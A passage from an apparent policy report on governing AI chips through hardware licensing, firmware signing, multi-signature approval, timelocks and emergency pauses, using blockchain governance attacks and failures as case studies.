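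To guard against a break in the cryptography, Petrie proposed giving each chip several types of block, some using different cryptographic algorithms and some using no cryptography. An attacker would have to defeat every type, as with a boot ROM that requires two signatures. But losing the key to any one type could stop the chip for good, so Petrie recommended keeping backup copies of the keys in several places.

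Some of these blocks would limit the number of licenses a chip could ever receive. One type records each license in one-time memory and needs about 2,000 bits for five years of daily licenses. Another type shares a secret with the authorizer, and each license reveals part of it. Petrie proposed monthly licenses for these blocks so that the secret would last. The hardware would therefore limit a regulator's ability to require more frequent renewals later.

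For the main type, Petrie suggested licenses that last for days, which leaves time to restore a broken connection or deliver licenses by satellite or on a physical storage device. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, at two licenses per block a day, would need 2 billion licenses a day.

The blocks check for a license but not for a firmware version. To force an update, a regulator would have to ask for an attestation first and refuse a license to any chip with old firmware.

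*Resourced Authority* (2026) applies licensing to AI agents already in use. Each license specifies a model, a budget, a time window and a policy. People decide at intervals whether to renew the license, while the chip counts usage and stops at the limit. Between these decisions, the agent's actions must not depend on contact with the people who govern it. Those people still decide questions such as whether an agent has caused harm. Unused budget expires with the license, so an owner gains nothing by saving it past the end date.

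All of these remain proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey, still classed hardware-enforced licensing, off-switches, remote disablement and on-chip operation counters as needing research and development. It considered licensing deployable today only as a form of regulatory reporting. Petrie was more hopeful about firmware in 2024, estimating a proof of concept in three months, a sturdier version in six, and deployment within a year. But only the manufacturers could carry out that plan, because secure boot rejects firmware written by outsiders.

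### What current chips document

For the 2024 design, Petrie assumed that the H100 already had the necessary protections, based on a product brief in which Nvidia listed "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". Later documents add some detail, mostly about secure boot.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which include the H100 and B200, each contain a dedicated security processor that starts from an immutable boot ROM. The processor checks the signature on the next piece of firmware, which then verifies and loads the main firmware. The signature uses a 3,072-bit RSA key, which is longer than the 2,048-bit keys that NIST plans to retire but would be no safer against a large quantum computer. For another Blackwell product, Nvidia's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition*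 (2025) simply lists "Secure boot with root of trust".

The security processor can also change some settings, including whether confidential computing is on, without a firmware update. This is another reason for attestation to cover more than the firmware version.

Nvidia documents limits on going back to older firmware for several products:

- On Hopper systems that use its Secure AI features with firmware 1.8.0 or later, a return to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported", according to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*.
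- Nvidia's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* rule out downgrading that network card below version 40.45.1020. Petrie and Aarne had named the ConnectX family as a possible basis for a guarantee processor.
- On the DGX B200, a server with Blackwell GPUs, one component cannot return to an earlier firmware bundle from bundle 26.07.1 on. Nvidia's *Known Issues* describes this as "a design limitation".

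"Not supported" could mean that a version counter blocks the older firmware, or only that Nvidia does not promise it will work. Either is acceptable to a customer, but a regulator could rely only on a counter.

Updates to the DGX B200 are voluntary, and owners must download them manually. Servers with very old GPU firmware may need an intermediate version before they can install the latest one, so a regulator who raised the minimum version would have to allow time for two updates. One of the server's network cards loads new firmware only after a full power cut, not an ordinary restart. In rare cases, the server's management system reports the wrong firmware version during startup. A license that sets a minimum version would therefore have to check the firmware that is running, not the version an operator has installed or a management screen displays.

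The documented form of revocation uses attestation. Nvidia signs reference records of its drivers and GPU firmware, and a customer's software compares a GPU's attestation with them. If Nvidia revokes the certificate behind a record, that version is no longer usable and the customer must switch to another, according to Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. A certificate can also be on hold, which produces a warning, according to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*.

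In release notes for its confidential-computing software, Nvidia (2025) set minimum firmware versions, such as 1.8.0 for the H100, and recommended regular attestation. This resembles the voluntary half of the flexHEG update process, in which old firmware is no longer trusted but can still run. In the strictest mode, the driver accepts no work until the attestation software, or the user by hand, marks the GPU as ready. This suits customers who want to protect their own data and have no reason to skip the check, but an owner whom the check was meant to restrain would have a reason to skip it.

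Outsiders cannot easily judge how strong these protections are. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) attributes the difficulty of analyzing the system partly to a lack of public specifications, and Petrie could not establish how much spare fuse memory the H100 has for recording licenses. The documents do make clear that Nvidia controls updates, since it signs the firmware and decides which versions to revoke.

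## Who can approve a change

Nvidia signs the firmware for its chips, so anyone who could use its signing keys could change what those chips do. A smart contract with a single administrator has the same weakness. Developers who want to share this power usually require signatures from several named people, or let everyone who holds a project's tokens vote. Attackers have taken control of contracts under all three arrangements.

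### One key

A single key makes urgent repairs quick, but if its holder loses it, nobody can upgrade the contract again. Theft is the other danger.

Wang and colleagues identified 14 malicious upgrades, which together cost about $115 million. Stolen keys caused most of them. The second-largest loss, about $32 million at Meerkat Finance in March 2021, was a "rug pull", in which a project's own operators take users' money. Protecting keys from theft does not prevent a rug pull, because the operators already hold them. At Perpy Finance, anyone could use the upgrade function, so the attacker did not need to steal a key.

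The damage also depends on how much one key controls. In March 2024 an attacker compromised a contract that governed several others at Wilder World, a virtual-world project. The attacker used it to install malicious upgrades in eight contracts and stole about $1.8 million. A chip maker that signed the firmware for eight products with one key would be exposed in the same way.

Wang and colleagues found that the malicious code was usually simple. It often allowed only one account, named in the code, to run it or profit from it, whereas legitimate code more often looks up permissions in a stored list. Attackers who replaced a whole contract stopped it from working, while those who added a function to the existing code could stay hidden for longer. A reviewer could look for similar signs in a firmware update, such as an exemption for one customer. But if a single key is enough to approve an update,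 the key's holder can install it without anyone else seeing the code first.

### Several signatures

Under k-of-n approval, a thief needs k keys instead of one. Suppose that n people each hold a key and that each key has a probability p of being stolen, independently of the others. The probability that a thief obtains enough keys to make a change is

P(capture) = Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i), summed from i = k to i = n,

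where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys from n.

The opposite danger is deadlock, in which too few signers are available to approve a change. If n − k signers are missing, the remaining k can still approve one, so deadlock requires at least n − k + 1 missing signers. The same formula gives the probability of deadlock, with n − k + 1 in place of k and the chance that a signer is unavailable in place of p.

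The table gives a hypothetical example with five signers. Each has a 5% chance of having their key stolen and, separately, a 5% chance of being unavailable.

| Signatures required | Chance of capture | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Giving five people a key each and accepting any one signature is much riskier than using a single key that a thief has a 5% chance of obtaining. Requiring three of the five signatures makes both capture (a thief obtaining enough keys to approve a change) and deadlock (too few keyholders signing to approve one) unlikely. Requiring four or five reduces the risk of capture further but makes deadlock more common.

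In a group of n signers, the minimum number needed to make a change and the minimum number needed to block one always add up to n + 1. Designers therefore cannot make both harder at once for a group of a given size. They can add signers, but this makes capture easier unless they also raise the number of signatures required.

According to the security firm Halborn, the lending service Radiant Capital required signatures from only three of eleven people, which gave an attacker many possible targets. With the same 5% chance of theft per key, a three-of-eleven rule has a 1.5% chance of capture, about 13 times that of three of five. In October 2024, attackers obtained the three approvals they needed. Wang and colleagues put the loss at about $58 million, the largest of their 14 cases, while Halborn estimated it at $53 million.

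Radiant then cut the number of signers to seven and required four signatures, according to a post-mortem quoted by Digital Money Box (2024). On the same assumptions, the new rule would reduce the chance of capture to about 0.02%. But this figure is probably far too optimistic, because the attackers did not steal the three keys independently.

### Signers who fail together

Radiant's three compromised signers were long-standing developers who worked in different places and used hardware wallets, small devices that keep a private key off the owner's computer. Radiant said these precautions made a coordinated physical attack less likely, The Record reported. The attackers instead used malware that displayed a legitimate transaction on the signers' screens while the signers approved a different one.

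Accounts of the theft differ on whether the attackers also obtained the keys. Wang and colleagues attribute it to several compromised private keys, while Halborn writes that the attackers tricked the signers into approving malicious transactions. The difference affects the remedy, because a hardware wallet makes a key hard to copy but will still sign a harmful transaction if its owner approves it.

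Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) describes Radiant as one of three thefts that followed the same pattern. The other two were the thefts of $230 million from the Indian exchange WazirX in July 2024 and $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. In all three, the attackers compromised the computers that people used to manage smart contracts, so that what the users saw differed from what they signed. The attackers did not exploit a flaw in the contracts themselves. Garcia (2026), in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*, calls the Bybit theft the largest in cryptocurrency history.

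Requiring more signatures mostly adds delay and does little to prevent capture if every signer relies on the same false display. Suppose, in the five-signer example, that there is also a 1% chance that a flaw in shared software lets an attacker deceive all five signers. The chance of capture under a three-of-five rule then rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Requiring all five signatures lowers it only to 1.0%, because an attacker who deceives every signer can still get all five. It also raises the chance of deadlock from 0.12% to 22.6%.

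The theft from Chainflip, a service for swapping tokens between blockchains, shows that a high signing threshold can be misleading. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* reports that 100 of the service's 150 validators had to take part in each signature. Each was supposed to hold only part of the signing key, which changed every three days, yet the thief's transaction carried a genuine signature. If each validator had an independent 5% chance of compromise, the chance that at least 100 would be compromised is less than one in 10^90. A common cause is far more likely. Chainflip said that it had identified how the key was exposed and had prevented it from happening again, but it had not published its findings.

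The Drift exchange lost about $280 million on April 1, 2026, after attackers took over the powers of its Security Council. Drift's website listed a little over $400 million in total deposits. The security firm BlockSec found that the council needed two of five signatures, and that attackers had misled two members into signing in advance. Garcia reports that the signed transactions took effect weeks later because a feature of the Solana blockchain kept them from expiring.

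A higher threshold would have forced the attackers to mislead more people, and an expiry date on each approval would have limited how long they could wait before using the signatures. Chip designers could adopt both measures. A signature on a firmware update could lapse if the other approvers did not sign within a few days. Otherwise, an attacker could combine a government's approval from one year with a stolen key the next.

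Approvers also need a way to check what they are signing without relying on the same equipment. For firmware, each approver could compile the source code on its own computers and sign only if the result matched the proposed update exactly. If the approvers all accepted a finished file from the chip maker, an attacker who had tampered with the maker's computers could deceive them all. Independent compilation requires the maker to share its source code and does not reveal flaws in that code, so the approvers would still have to review the code and test the update.

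### Token votes

Many blockchain projects let token holders vote on changes, usually with one vote per token. Developers call such a group a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. Holders can often delegate their votes to someone who follows the project more closely. A proposal normally needs a majority and a quorum, meaning a minimum number of votes.

A token vote does not depend on a few named signers, but anyone can buy votes. Wang and colleagues list two malicious upgrades that attackers carried out by vote. They caused losses of about $1 million at Atlantis Loans in June 2023 and about $16 million at Curio in March 2024.

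Neutron, a blockchain in the Cosmos group of networks, suffered a similar attack in September 2026. *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (Toon, 2026) reports that a proposal titled "AI Agent Takeover" gave an attacker control of two applications that held $4.9 million and $4.4 million. The attacker reportedly spent only $20,199 on the tokens needed to pass the proposal.

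Neutron's operators paused the network, which trapped an estimated $5 million. The operators of the neighbouring Cosmos Hub stopped their network for more than 24 hours to secure another $2.2 million. The attacker got away with only about 20% of the money. Neutron had entered a "long-term maintenance phase" earlier in the year, and votes had become cheap while the applications still held millions of dollars. An attacker profits from buying control whenever the money they can extract, plus what they can recover by selling the tokens afterwards, exceeds the cost of the votes.

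There have been other cases like Neutron. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 28 attacks on DAOs. In 10 of them, the attackers bought tokens on the open market. Some DAOs now require staking, which means voters must lock up their tokens for a period, so an attacker who damages the project cannot sell before the tokens lose value. The paper's sample includes 15 DAOs that require staking, and none of them had suffered an attack with bought tokens.

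Staking has concentrated power in another way, however. Curve, an exchange, gives the most votes and income to people who lock their tokens for four years. Many holders prefer to hand their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them, passes on most of the income and keeps the votes. Pahari and colleagues found that the intermediary Convex controlled 53% of the voting power at Curve, and that Aura controlled 65% at Balancer. An attacker who cannot afford to buy and lock that many tokens might try to gain control of the intermediary.

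Even without intermediaries, a few participants usually hold most of the votes. Pahari and colleagues studied 48 DAOs on Ethereum with large treasuries. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power. Most of the DAOs require holders to register before they vote, and on average only 21% of the eligible tokens in those DAOs were registered. Many of the unregistered tokens were held on exchanges or in lending contracts, whose users often cannot vote.

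Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, measured delegated voting power in 52 DAOs, using data from October 5, 2026. The largest delegate held a median of about 42% of delegated voting power, and the ten largest together held about 98%. In about two-thirds of the 38 DAOs where they could calculate it, the largest delegate alone could reach a quorum. Madhwal and colleagues cautioned that reaching a quorum is not the same as passing a proposal. However, one person may control several delegate accounts, so power could be more concentrated than measured.

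Low turnout makes capture even easier. White reports in *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks* that two wallets voted on the proposal to wind down Abracadabra, the project behind a digital dollar. An earlier vote with similarly low turnout had put a different group in charge. Wallets controlled by the project later moved about $8.3 million of its assets without explanation.

### Approval rules proposed for AI chips

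The early flexHEG literature mentions shared approval but gives little detail on how to arrange it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo calling for research on the design, proposed that the rules on AI chips come from a "multilateral decision-making process". It suggested renewing the firmware through periodic updates, "e.g. using multisignature contracts", but did not specify who would sign or how many signatures a change would need.

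Aarne and Petrie developed the idea a year later. In their basic version, a small group of approvers, mostly major states or blocs, must all sign every firmware update. The manufacturer stores the approvers' public keys in each guarantee processor during assembly. Smaller states could form a bloc that acts as one approver.

Requiring unanimous approval means no approver has to live under a rule it rejected. But as Aarne and Petrie noted, it also lets the approver most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can be. Adding approvers makes abuse harder, but it also slows agreement and makes it more likely that one of them will be very tolerant of risk.

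Counting only absent signers underestimates the risk of deadlock, because a state can also refuse to sign on purpose. It may want a concession on another issue, or it may benefit from the flaw that an update would fix. Aarne and Petrie treat firmware updates and rule changes as the same thing, so an approver who can veto new rules could also veto a security patch.

A lower approval threshold for patches would help only if the device could distinguish a patch from a new rule. Designers could store the ruleset separately from the code that enforces it and require different signatures for each. But a change to the code could still alter how the device applies an unchanged rule, for example by leaving some operations out of a count. The group that approves patches would therefore have some power over the rules.

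States that distrust one another are in some respects better signers than colleagues at one company, because they are unlikely to use the same computers or believe the same false message. They would still share the guarantee processor, whose designer might have left a backdoor in it. Aarne and Petrie suggested that two rival blocs could each build a processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device might lock if their outputs differed. This would add to the cost, and both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. One solution would be to nest one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

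### Supermajorities and collusion

A supermajority rule prevents a single state from blocking every change. In the version that Aarne and Petrie discuss, states could have different numbers of votes, and large multinational companies might negotiate votes of their own. A device would accept an update that had k of the n votes.

States in the minority would then have to obey rules they had opposed. Aarne and Petrie gave the example of a ruleset that slows down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one country. Other countries might adopt it over a political dispute, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on enough votes to block a change alone.

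Blocking an update that needs k of n votes takes n − k + 1 refusals, one more than the n − k that Aarne and Petrie give. If an update needs six votes out of nine and three states refuse, the other six can still pass it, so a fourth state must refuse to block it. In a treaty, that one-vote difference would decide whether a state had a veto.

When votes are unequal, as in the DAOs, the number of members is a poor guide to who has control. Suppose ten states share 100 votes and an update needs 67. Two large states have 35 votes each, and the other eight share the remaining 30. The two large states can together pass any update, and either can block one alone. The eight small states can't pass or block an update even if they all agree, because blocking takes 34 votes.

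Some states might accept the risk of being outvoted. Aarne and Petrie noted that a supermajority could restrain a state that was becoming too powerful, and that states might agree to this if they could not predict which of them that state would be.

### Different thresholds for different changes

Refusing to sign gives an approver much more power when firmware expires. If all approvers must sign each renewal, any one of them can stop every chip in the system by withholding its signature until the firmware expires. Aarne and Petrie considered an approver that had secretly found a way around the safeguards on its own chips. It could refuse to sign an update, let its rivals' chips lock, and keep using its own.

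Their proposal to let some of the approvers extend the current firmware would weaken this threat, but the fewer signatures an extension needs, the easier it is to renew old rules in secret. With three approvers, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures needed for an extension | Who could secretly extend old rules | Who could stop all chips by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one approver | Only all three together |
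| 2 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 | Only all three together | Any one |

Requiring two of the three states to sign prevents any one of them from acting alone, but two could still threaten to stop the chips unless the third gave in to their demands. Aarne and Petrie mention that some people might welcome this leverage, for instance to secure a fairer distribution of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules.

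Operating licenses raise the same question for individual chip owners. Aarne and Petrie suggested that a license from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. An owner's chips would then be disabled only if all of those states refused to license them. This protects owners from a hostile government, but one sympathetic state, or a thief with one state's key, could keep a chip running after every other state wanted it stopped.

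Whether states would keep to such an agreement depends partly on how much they could gain by breaking it. Aarne and Petrie modeled two rival powers that can cooperate or race to develop AI. Cooperation is worth 1 to each. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it is worth nothing, and so is a catastrophe, which has probability d. If the state that breaks the agreement first has a probability w of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, breaking it pays when

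W · (1 − d) · w > 1.

With W = 1.5 and d = 10%, the first state to break the agreement would need more than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie thought a state was unlikely to have such odds under an agreement based on verification, because the other side would detect the breach quickly and could respond at once. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that can bypass them has a larger advantage, since its rivals need time to remove the restrictions from their own chips.

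The model does not include the power to withhold updates, but that power would increase w further. A state that could both bypass its own safeguards and shut down its rivals' chips might well exceed 74%. The result depends heavily on how much states value winning. With W = 2 and the same risk of catastrophe, a 56% chance would be enough.

Aarne and Petrie also considered accepting the veto. They reasoned that if AI could endanger everyone, each major power might fairly claim the right to stop its development. The veto could apply only to chips used for research, while chips that run existing AI systems would fall back on a baseline ruleset. A failed negotiation would then halt new research without shutting down services that people rely on. But they expected that major states would not accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely.

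## Delays and emergency stops

If a stolen key or a captured vote can change a system immediately, nobody has time to react. Many developers therefore add a timelock, a mandatory wait before a change takes effect, but it also delays repairs. At the lending services Aave and Compound, known faults remained unfixed for a week or more while the fixes went through the approval process.

### How a timelock works

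On a blockchain, the timelock is usually a contract that holds the administrator's role. Signers or voters can give it instructions but cannot change the system themselves. A change goes through four steps:

1. The signers or voters approve an exact set of instructions, such as replacing the implementation behind a proxy.
2. Someone queues the instructions in the timelock, which records them with the earliest time they may run.
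3. Everyone waits. Anyone can read the queued instructions, and in some systems somebody has the power to cancel them.
4. When the time is up, someone executes the instructions and the change takes effect.

A timelock's delay gives people time to inspect a change and users time to leave before it applies to them. But Madhwal and colleagues stressed that a timelock does not by itself stop an unsafe change. They thought it most useful when people can detect the problem and someone has the authority to cancel, veto or pause the change before the delay ends. If nobody has that authority, users can protect themselves only by leaving.

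Let d be the chance that somebody detects a harmful change during the delay, and c the chance that someone then cancels it in time. The delay stops the change with probability d · c. If d is 90% and c is 50%, that is 45%. A longer delay that raised d to 95% would add only 2.5 percentage points if c stayed the same. If nobody can cancel the change, c is zero and no delay will stop it, however long.

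### A harmful proposal in disguise

Holders of the TORN token vote on changes to parts of Tornado Cash, a payment-mixing service, and they once failed to detect a dangerous one. The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) reported that on May 20, 2023, they approved an upgrade that was supposedly the same as an earlier one but contained an extra function. An attacker used that function to gain 1.2 million votes and control of all later decisions, and took about 483,000 TORN.

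Within a week, voters passed the attacker's proposal to hand back control. Fortune (2023) reported that the attacker took more than $1 million. The attacker could not reach the money that users were mixing, because nobody can change the contracts that hold it. The Block noted one exception, an upgradeable pool on the Gnosis Chain network.

*SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024) blames the general lack of any guarantee that a proposal's description matches its code. It also cites Beanstalk, where an attacker described a proposal as a donation to Ukraine and used it to steal the project's assets.

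Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such mismatches in more than 10,000 proposals that had taken effect. They found 69 with clear malicious intent, involving more than 500 ether, Ethereum's currency. The projects have confirmed nine of the 69. Another 475 showed careless practices that left voters poorly informed.

The detection tool can run while voting is still open. It simulates the proposal, records each action the code takes, and has a language model look for a passage in the description that justifies it. If the model finds none, the tool raises an alarm. In tests, the tool caught 98.3% of mismatches, and 81.7% of its alarms were correct.

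A similar tool could compare a firmware update with its release notes, which a busy approver might otherwise trust without checking. It would not catch every discrepancy, because code can behave differently when conditions change. Cai and colleagues gave the example of a transfer whose size depends on a price when the code runs.

### Repairs that had to wait

In May 2023, an upgrade gave Aave new interest-rate contracts that were incompatible with the older version of Aave on the Polygon network. Users there could no longer deposit, borrow, repay or withdraw four types of asset. The security firm BlockSec estimated that the fault affected about $110 million (CoinDesk, 2023).

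The money was safe, but releasing it required another vote. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Around $110 million "stuck" in Aave protocol on Polygon* quoted the developers' timetable: one day before voting could start, three days of voting, a one-day timelock on Ethereum, then a two-day timelock on Polygon. Without the timelocks, the process would have taken four days instead of seven.

Aave had an emergency pause, but its developers advised against using it. They explained in the forum thread *Aave V2 Interest Rate Curve Recommendations from Gauntlet* (2023) that a pause would have kept borrowers from protecting their loans by depositing other assets as security.

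Waiting cost Compound more because its bug paid out money. On September 29, 2021, an upgrade that had passed by 729,781 votes to none changed how the service distributed its COMP token as a reward. The upgrade let some users claim far more COMP than they were due. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* quoted founder Robert Leshner as saying there were no "admin controls or community tools" to stop the distribution. Any change required a seven-day process. Compound had adopted that process partly to keep anyone from rushing malicious code through, according to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*.

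Leshner first put the worst case at 280,000 COMP. By October 14, users had wrongly claimed about 363,000 COMP and returned 163,000, according to Compound (2021). At roughly $300 each, the roughly 200,000 tokens not returned were worth about $60 million.

But the wait also prevented a second mistake. Within hours of the discovery, a community member proposed switching off all COMP rewards, and voters approved the proposal. The proposer cancelled the change on October 6, before it took effect, because it would have broken other services that relied on claiming COMP. A more careful repair took effect on October 8.

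Compound had to wait again the following year. CoinDesk's *Market for Compound Ether Token 'Frozen' After Code Bug Kills Price Feed* (2022) reported on August 30 that faulty code had effectively halted Compound's ether market. Gilbert, in *Compound ETH Market Frozen Due to Upgrade Bug*, put the market's size at $800 million and wrote that users would be unable to withdraw for about a week. Borrowers could still add collateral, but some would lose it as soon as the market reopened if the price of ether had fallen far enough.

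Three firms had audited the new price-feed code, but Rekt's *Compound Errors* noted that the developers changed it again 26 days after the latest audit report. The repair only had to restore the previous version, but it still had to wait as long as any other change.

### Pauses and security councils

Developers can reduce these costs by separating the power to stop a system from the power to change it. A pause can then take effect within minutes, while upgrades still have to wait.

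Aave used this arrangement on November 4, 2023, after an outside researcher reported a vulnerability that nobody had exploited. Aave paused one version of the service and froze certain assets in another. A later vote on BGD Labs' proposal *Disable Stable Borrows* lifted the freezes and applied a permanent fix.

The pause also created risks. Gauntlet's *Aave v2/v3 Security Incident Risk Analysis* warned that during the pause, borrowers could not repay loans or add collateral, and nobody could liquidate failing loans. A sharp fall in prices could therefore have left Aave with debts it could not recover.

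Madhwal and colleagues argued that the danger of an emergency power depends on its scope, what triggers it, who holds it, how long its effects last and whether anyone reviews its use. OpenZeppelin (2020) reported that in an early version of Compound's governance code, an account called the guardian could cancel any proposal that had not yet taken effect. The guardian could also bypass voting and replace the timelock's administrator, so a thief with its key could have taken over the system.

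Some projects give emergency powers to a security council, a group of named people who can act quickly if enough of them agree. A council that can install new code without a delay is an attractive target. Attackers robbed Drift through its Security Council.

Even a power that cannot replace code can be open to abuse. L2BEAT assesses layer-2 networks, which process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum. Its *Stages update* describes an administrator who can install a filter that blocks transactions from chosen senders. It reports no misuse of this power. The security council or token holders could remove the filter through an upgrade, but a minority of them could prevent its removal.

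### Exit windows

An exit window is the time users have to withdraw their money before an unwanted change takes effect. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* sets minimum windows for the layer-2 networks it rates:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades from outside the security council | At least 7 days to leave | At least 30 days to leave |
| Security council | At least 8 members, with 75% agreement; can act without the 7-day wait | Can act only on bugs detected on the blockchain |

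The Stage 2 limit on the council removes most of the judgment about what counts as an emergency. L2BEAT gives the example of Polygon zkEVM, which enters an emergency mode if someone submits two different valid proofs for the same batch of transactions. The two proofs cannot both be right, so the system has a bug regardless of anyone's motives.

In April 2026, L2BEAT shortened a different Stage 1 waiting period, the time allowed for challenging a false result, from seven days to five. According to L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update*, this leaves one day to resolve economic attacks and four to resolve network delays caused by unknown attacks. The seven-day exit window did not change. Chip designers could set a timelock in a similar way, by adding up the days reviewers need to compile an update, test it and object.

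Few networks meet these standards. Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* reported in 2025 that eight of the 136 projects reviewed by L2BEAT had reached Stage 1. IPTF, a project hosted on Ethereum's website, cites a 2025 study in which 86% of 129 projects allowed instant upgrades with no exit window. IPTF warns that an operator with this power can also remove users' means of exit.

Users may also be unable to leave even when a delay gives them time. *Beyond Stage 2* argues that withdrawing can cost too much, that applications may restrict withdrawals, and that users may have no trustworthy way to withdraw assets created on the layer-2 network itself.

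The owner of an AI chip has even fewer ways to avoid a change. With notice of a new rule, the owner could finish a training run or move some work to other hardware, but the chips in the data center would still be subject to the rule. A regulator who objected to a change could not withdraw chips already abroad. A timelock on chips would therefore be useful mainly for giving people time to inspect a change, and only if someone could cancel it.

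### How long a known flaw stays open on a chip

On AI chips, owners still have to install a repair after its timelock ends:

time a known flaw stays open = approval time + timelock + installation time.

Approval time here runs from the discovery of the flaw to the final signature, so it includes writing and testing the patch. Installation time can be as long as the owner's current license, which would be about three months in the flexHEG proposals, or one month for early firmware.

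Suppose that approval takes 10 days and the timelock lasts 7:

| License length | Maximum time open | Average time open | Maximum with no timelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 10 + 7 + 90 = 107 days | 62 days | 100 days |
| 30 days | 10 + 7 + 30 = 47 days | 32 days | 40 days |

This example uses the published license lengths, but the 10 and 7 days are invented, and the averages assume evenly spread renewal dates. Removing the timelock would save a week, while moving from 90-day to 30-day licenses would shorten the maximum by 60 days.

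A regulator could shorten the maximum delay by changing the licenses as soon as it learned of the flaw. If every license issued from that day expired on day 17, when the patch takes effect, the last unpatched chips would be those whose owners had renewed just before the discovery. The maximum delay would fall to 90 days with 90-day licenses and to 30 days with 30-day licenses. But owners would also learn from a sudden switch to short licenses that a patch was coming.

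### What a published patch reveals

A timelock allows inspection only if people can read the change before it takes effect. If the change fixes a flaw, they may be able to identify the flaw by comparing the old and new versions. A chip owner who identified it could exploit it until the old license expired. In the example above, that could be up to 97 days after publication with a 90-day license, or 37 days with a 30-day license.

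Aave faced a version of this problem in November 2023. Its developers kept the details of the flaw secret, but their public proposal named the feature they wanted to disable. The pause and freezes were already protecting the service, so this information was much less useful to an attacker.

The maker of an AI chip could show a patch only to the approvers and publish just its fingerprint until most chips had installed it. The public would then be unable to inspect the patch in time to object. If the approvers were rival states with their own data centers, each would also learn of the flaw before the others' chips were repaired. An approver could refuse to sign code it had not read, and few states would accept a secret patch from a rival.

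The best choice depends on who already knows about the flaw. If owners are exploiting it, secrecy achieves little and every day of delay does harm. But if only the person who reported it knows, publishing the patch early could cause the abuse it is meant to prevent.

### Halting a data center

Aave could pause before it published its repair, but pausing is harder on an AI chip. Pausing only the safeguard leaves the chip running without restrictions, while pausing the chip also shuts down that part of the owner's data center and any service that depends on it.

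Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG not to burden AI developers significantly. They roughly guessed that a significant burden would be a 1–2% increase in cost in typical cases, or 5% if regulations required it. A week's halt loses 1.9% of a year's computing time, so one emergency a year could use up the whole typical allowance. They also wanted false alarms to be rare, and nervous officials with an emergency power could cause many.

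A pause might be slow. An owner can block a stop order, so the regulator would have to withhold the next license, and a chip with a 90-day license could keep running for up to 90 days. Owners who cooperated could stop immediately, but they are probably not the ones exploiting the flaw.

A narrower pause would do less damage. Just as Aave froze some assets but not others, a chip could block large training runs while continuing to run existing AI models. But the chip would need working code to tell the two apart, and that code might contain the flaw.

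The power to pause also needs a time limit, or a temporary stop could become a permanent ban. Balancer's emergency power had a time limit, but it expired too early for the older pools. On chips, limiting the length of each pause would be safer than letting the power to pause expire while the chips are still in use.

### Which changes should wait

Petrie and Aarne suggested that different types of update could need approval from different parties and could depend on other conditions. One such condition could be a delay that applies only to some changes.

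Changes that create or transfer a power should be slow, including adding a signer, introducing a new kind of restriction and shortening the timelock itself. If a fast update could shorten the timelock, anyone able to make fast updates could remove the delay and then make any other change immediately.

Cancelling a queued change can be fast, and so can a repair that adds no power. Restoring the previous version might also be fast. After the 2021 fault, a member of Compound's community proposed a mechanism for reversing flawed changes. Such a mechanism might have shortened the 2022 freeze. On a chip with a version counter, the maker would have to sign the old code again under a higher version number. Restoring the old code would also bring back any flaw that the newer version had fixed.

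Deciding which updates are only repairs is difficult. Compound's faulty 2021 upgrade combined bug fixes with a new way of distributing rewards. The Tornado Cash attacker disguised a new power as something voters had already approved.

Even an honest repair can shift power between regulators and chip owners. Suppose a chip's operation counter leaves out one type of arithmetic, and a patch corrects it. A training run that was under the limit before the patch may now be over it. The owner would experience this as a stricter rule, even though the regulator would call it a repair. Applying the corrected count only to new training runs would reduce the effect, but owners could then start long runs before the patch arrived.

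Designers could build the chip so that fast updates cannot alter the list of signers, the license check or the timelock. This would block the most obvious abuses, but a fast update to the counting code could still weaken a limit.

They could also borrow L2BEAT's Stage 2 rule and allow fast repairs only when the system itself can prove that something is wrong. Two signed reports from one chip with different operation counts for the same period would prove a fault. But a counter that always left out the same arithmetic would produce consistent reports, so someone would have to judge whether the proposed repair was genuine.

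A fast patch could instead expire after a month unless the full group of signers confirmed it through the slow process. The designers would then have to decide what a chip does when a patch expires, because its version counter would prevent it from going back to the old firmware.

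## Permanent limits on what future updates may do

Signatures, votes and delays make a chip's rules harder to change, but anyone with enough approvals can still make any change, including one that stops the chip. They can use that power to extract money, information or obedience from the chip's owner, who may have bought the hardware years earlier under different rules. Designers could instead keep most of the code patchable but build in a few guarantees that no update can break, whoever signs it.

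### The dispute over kill switches

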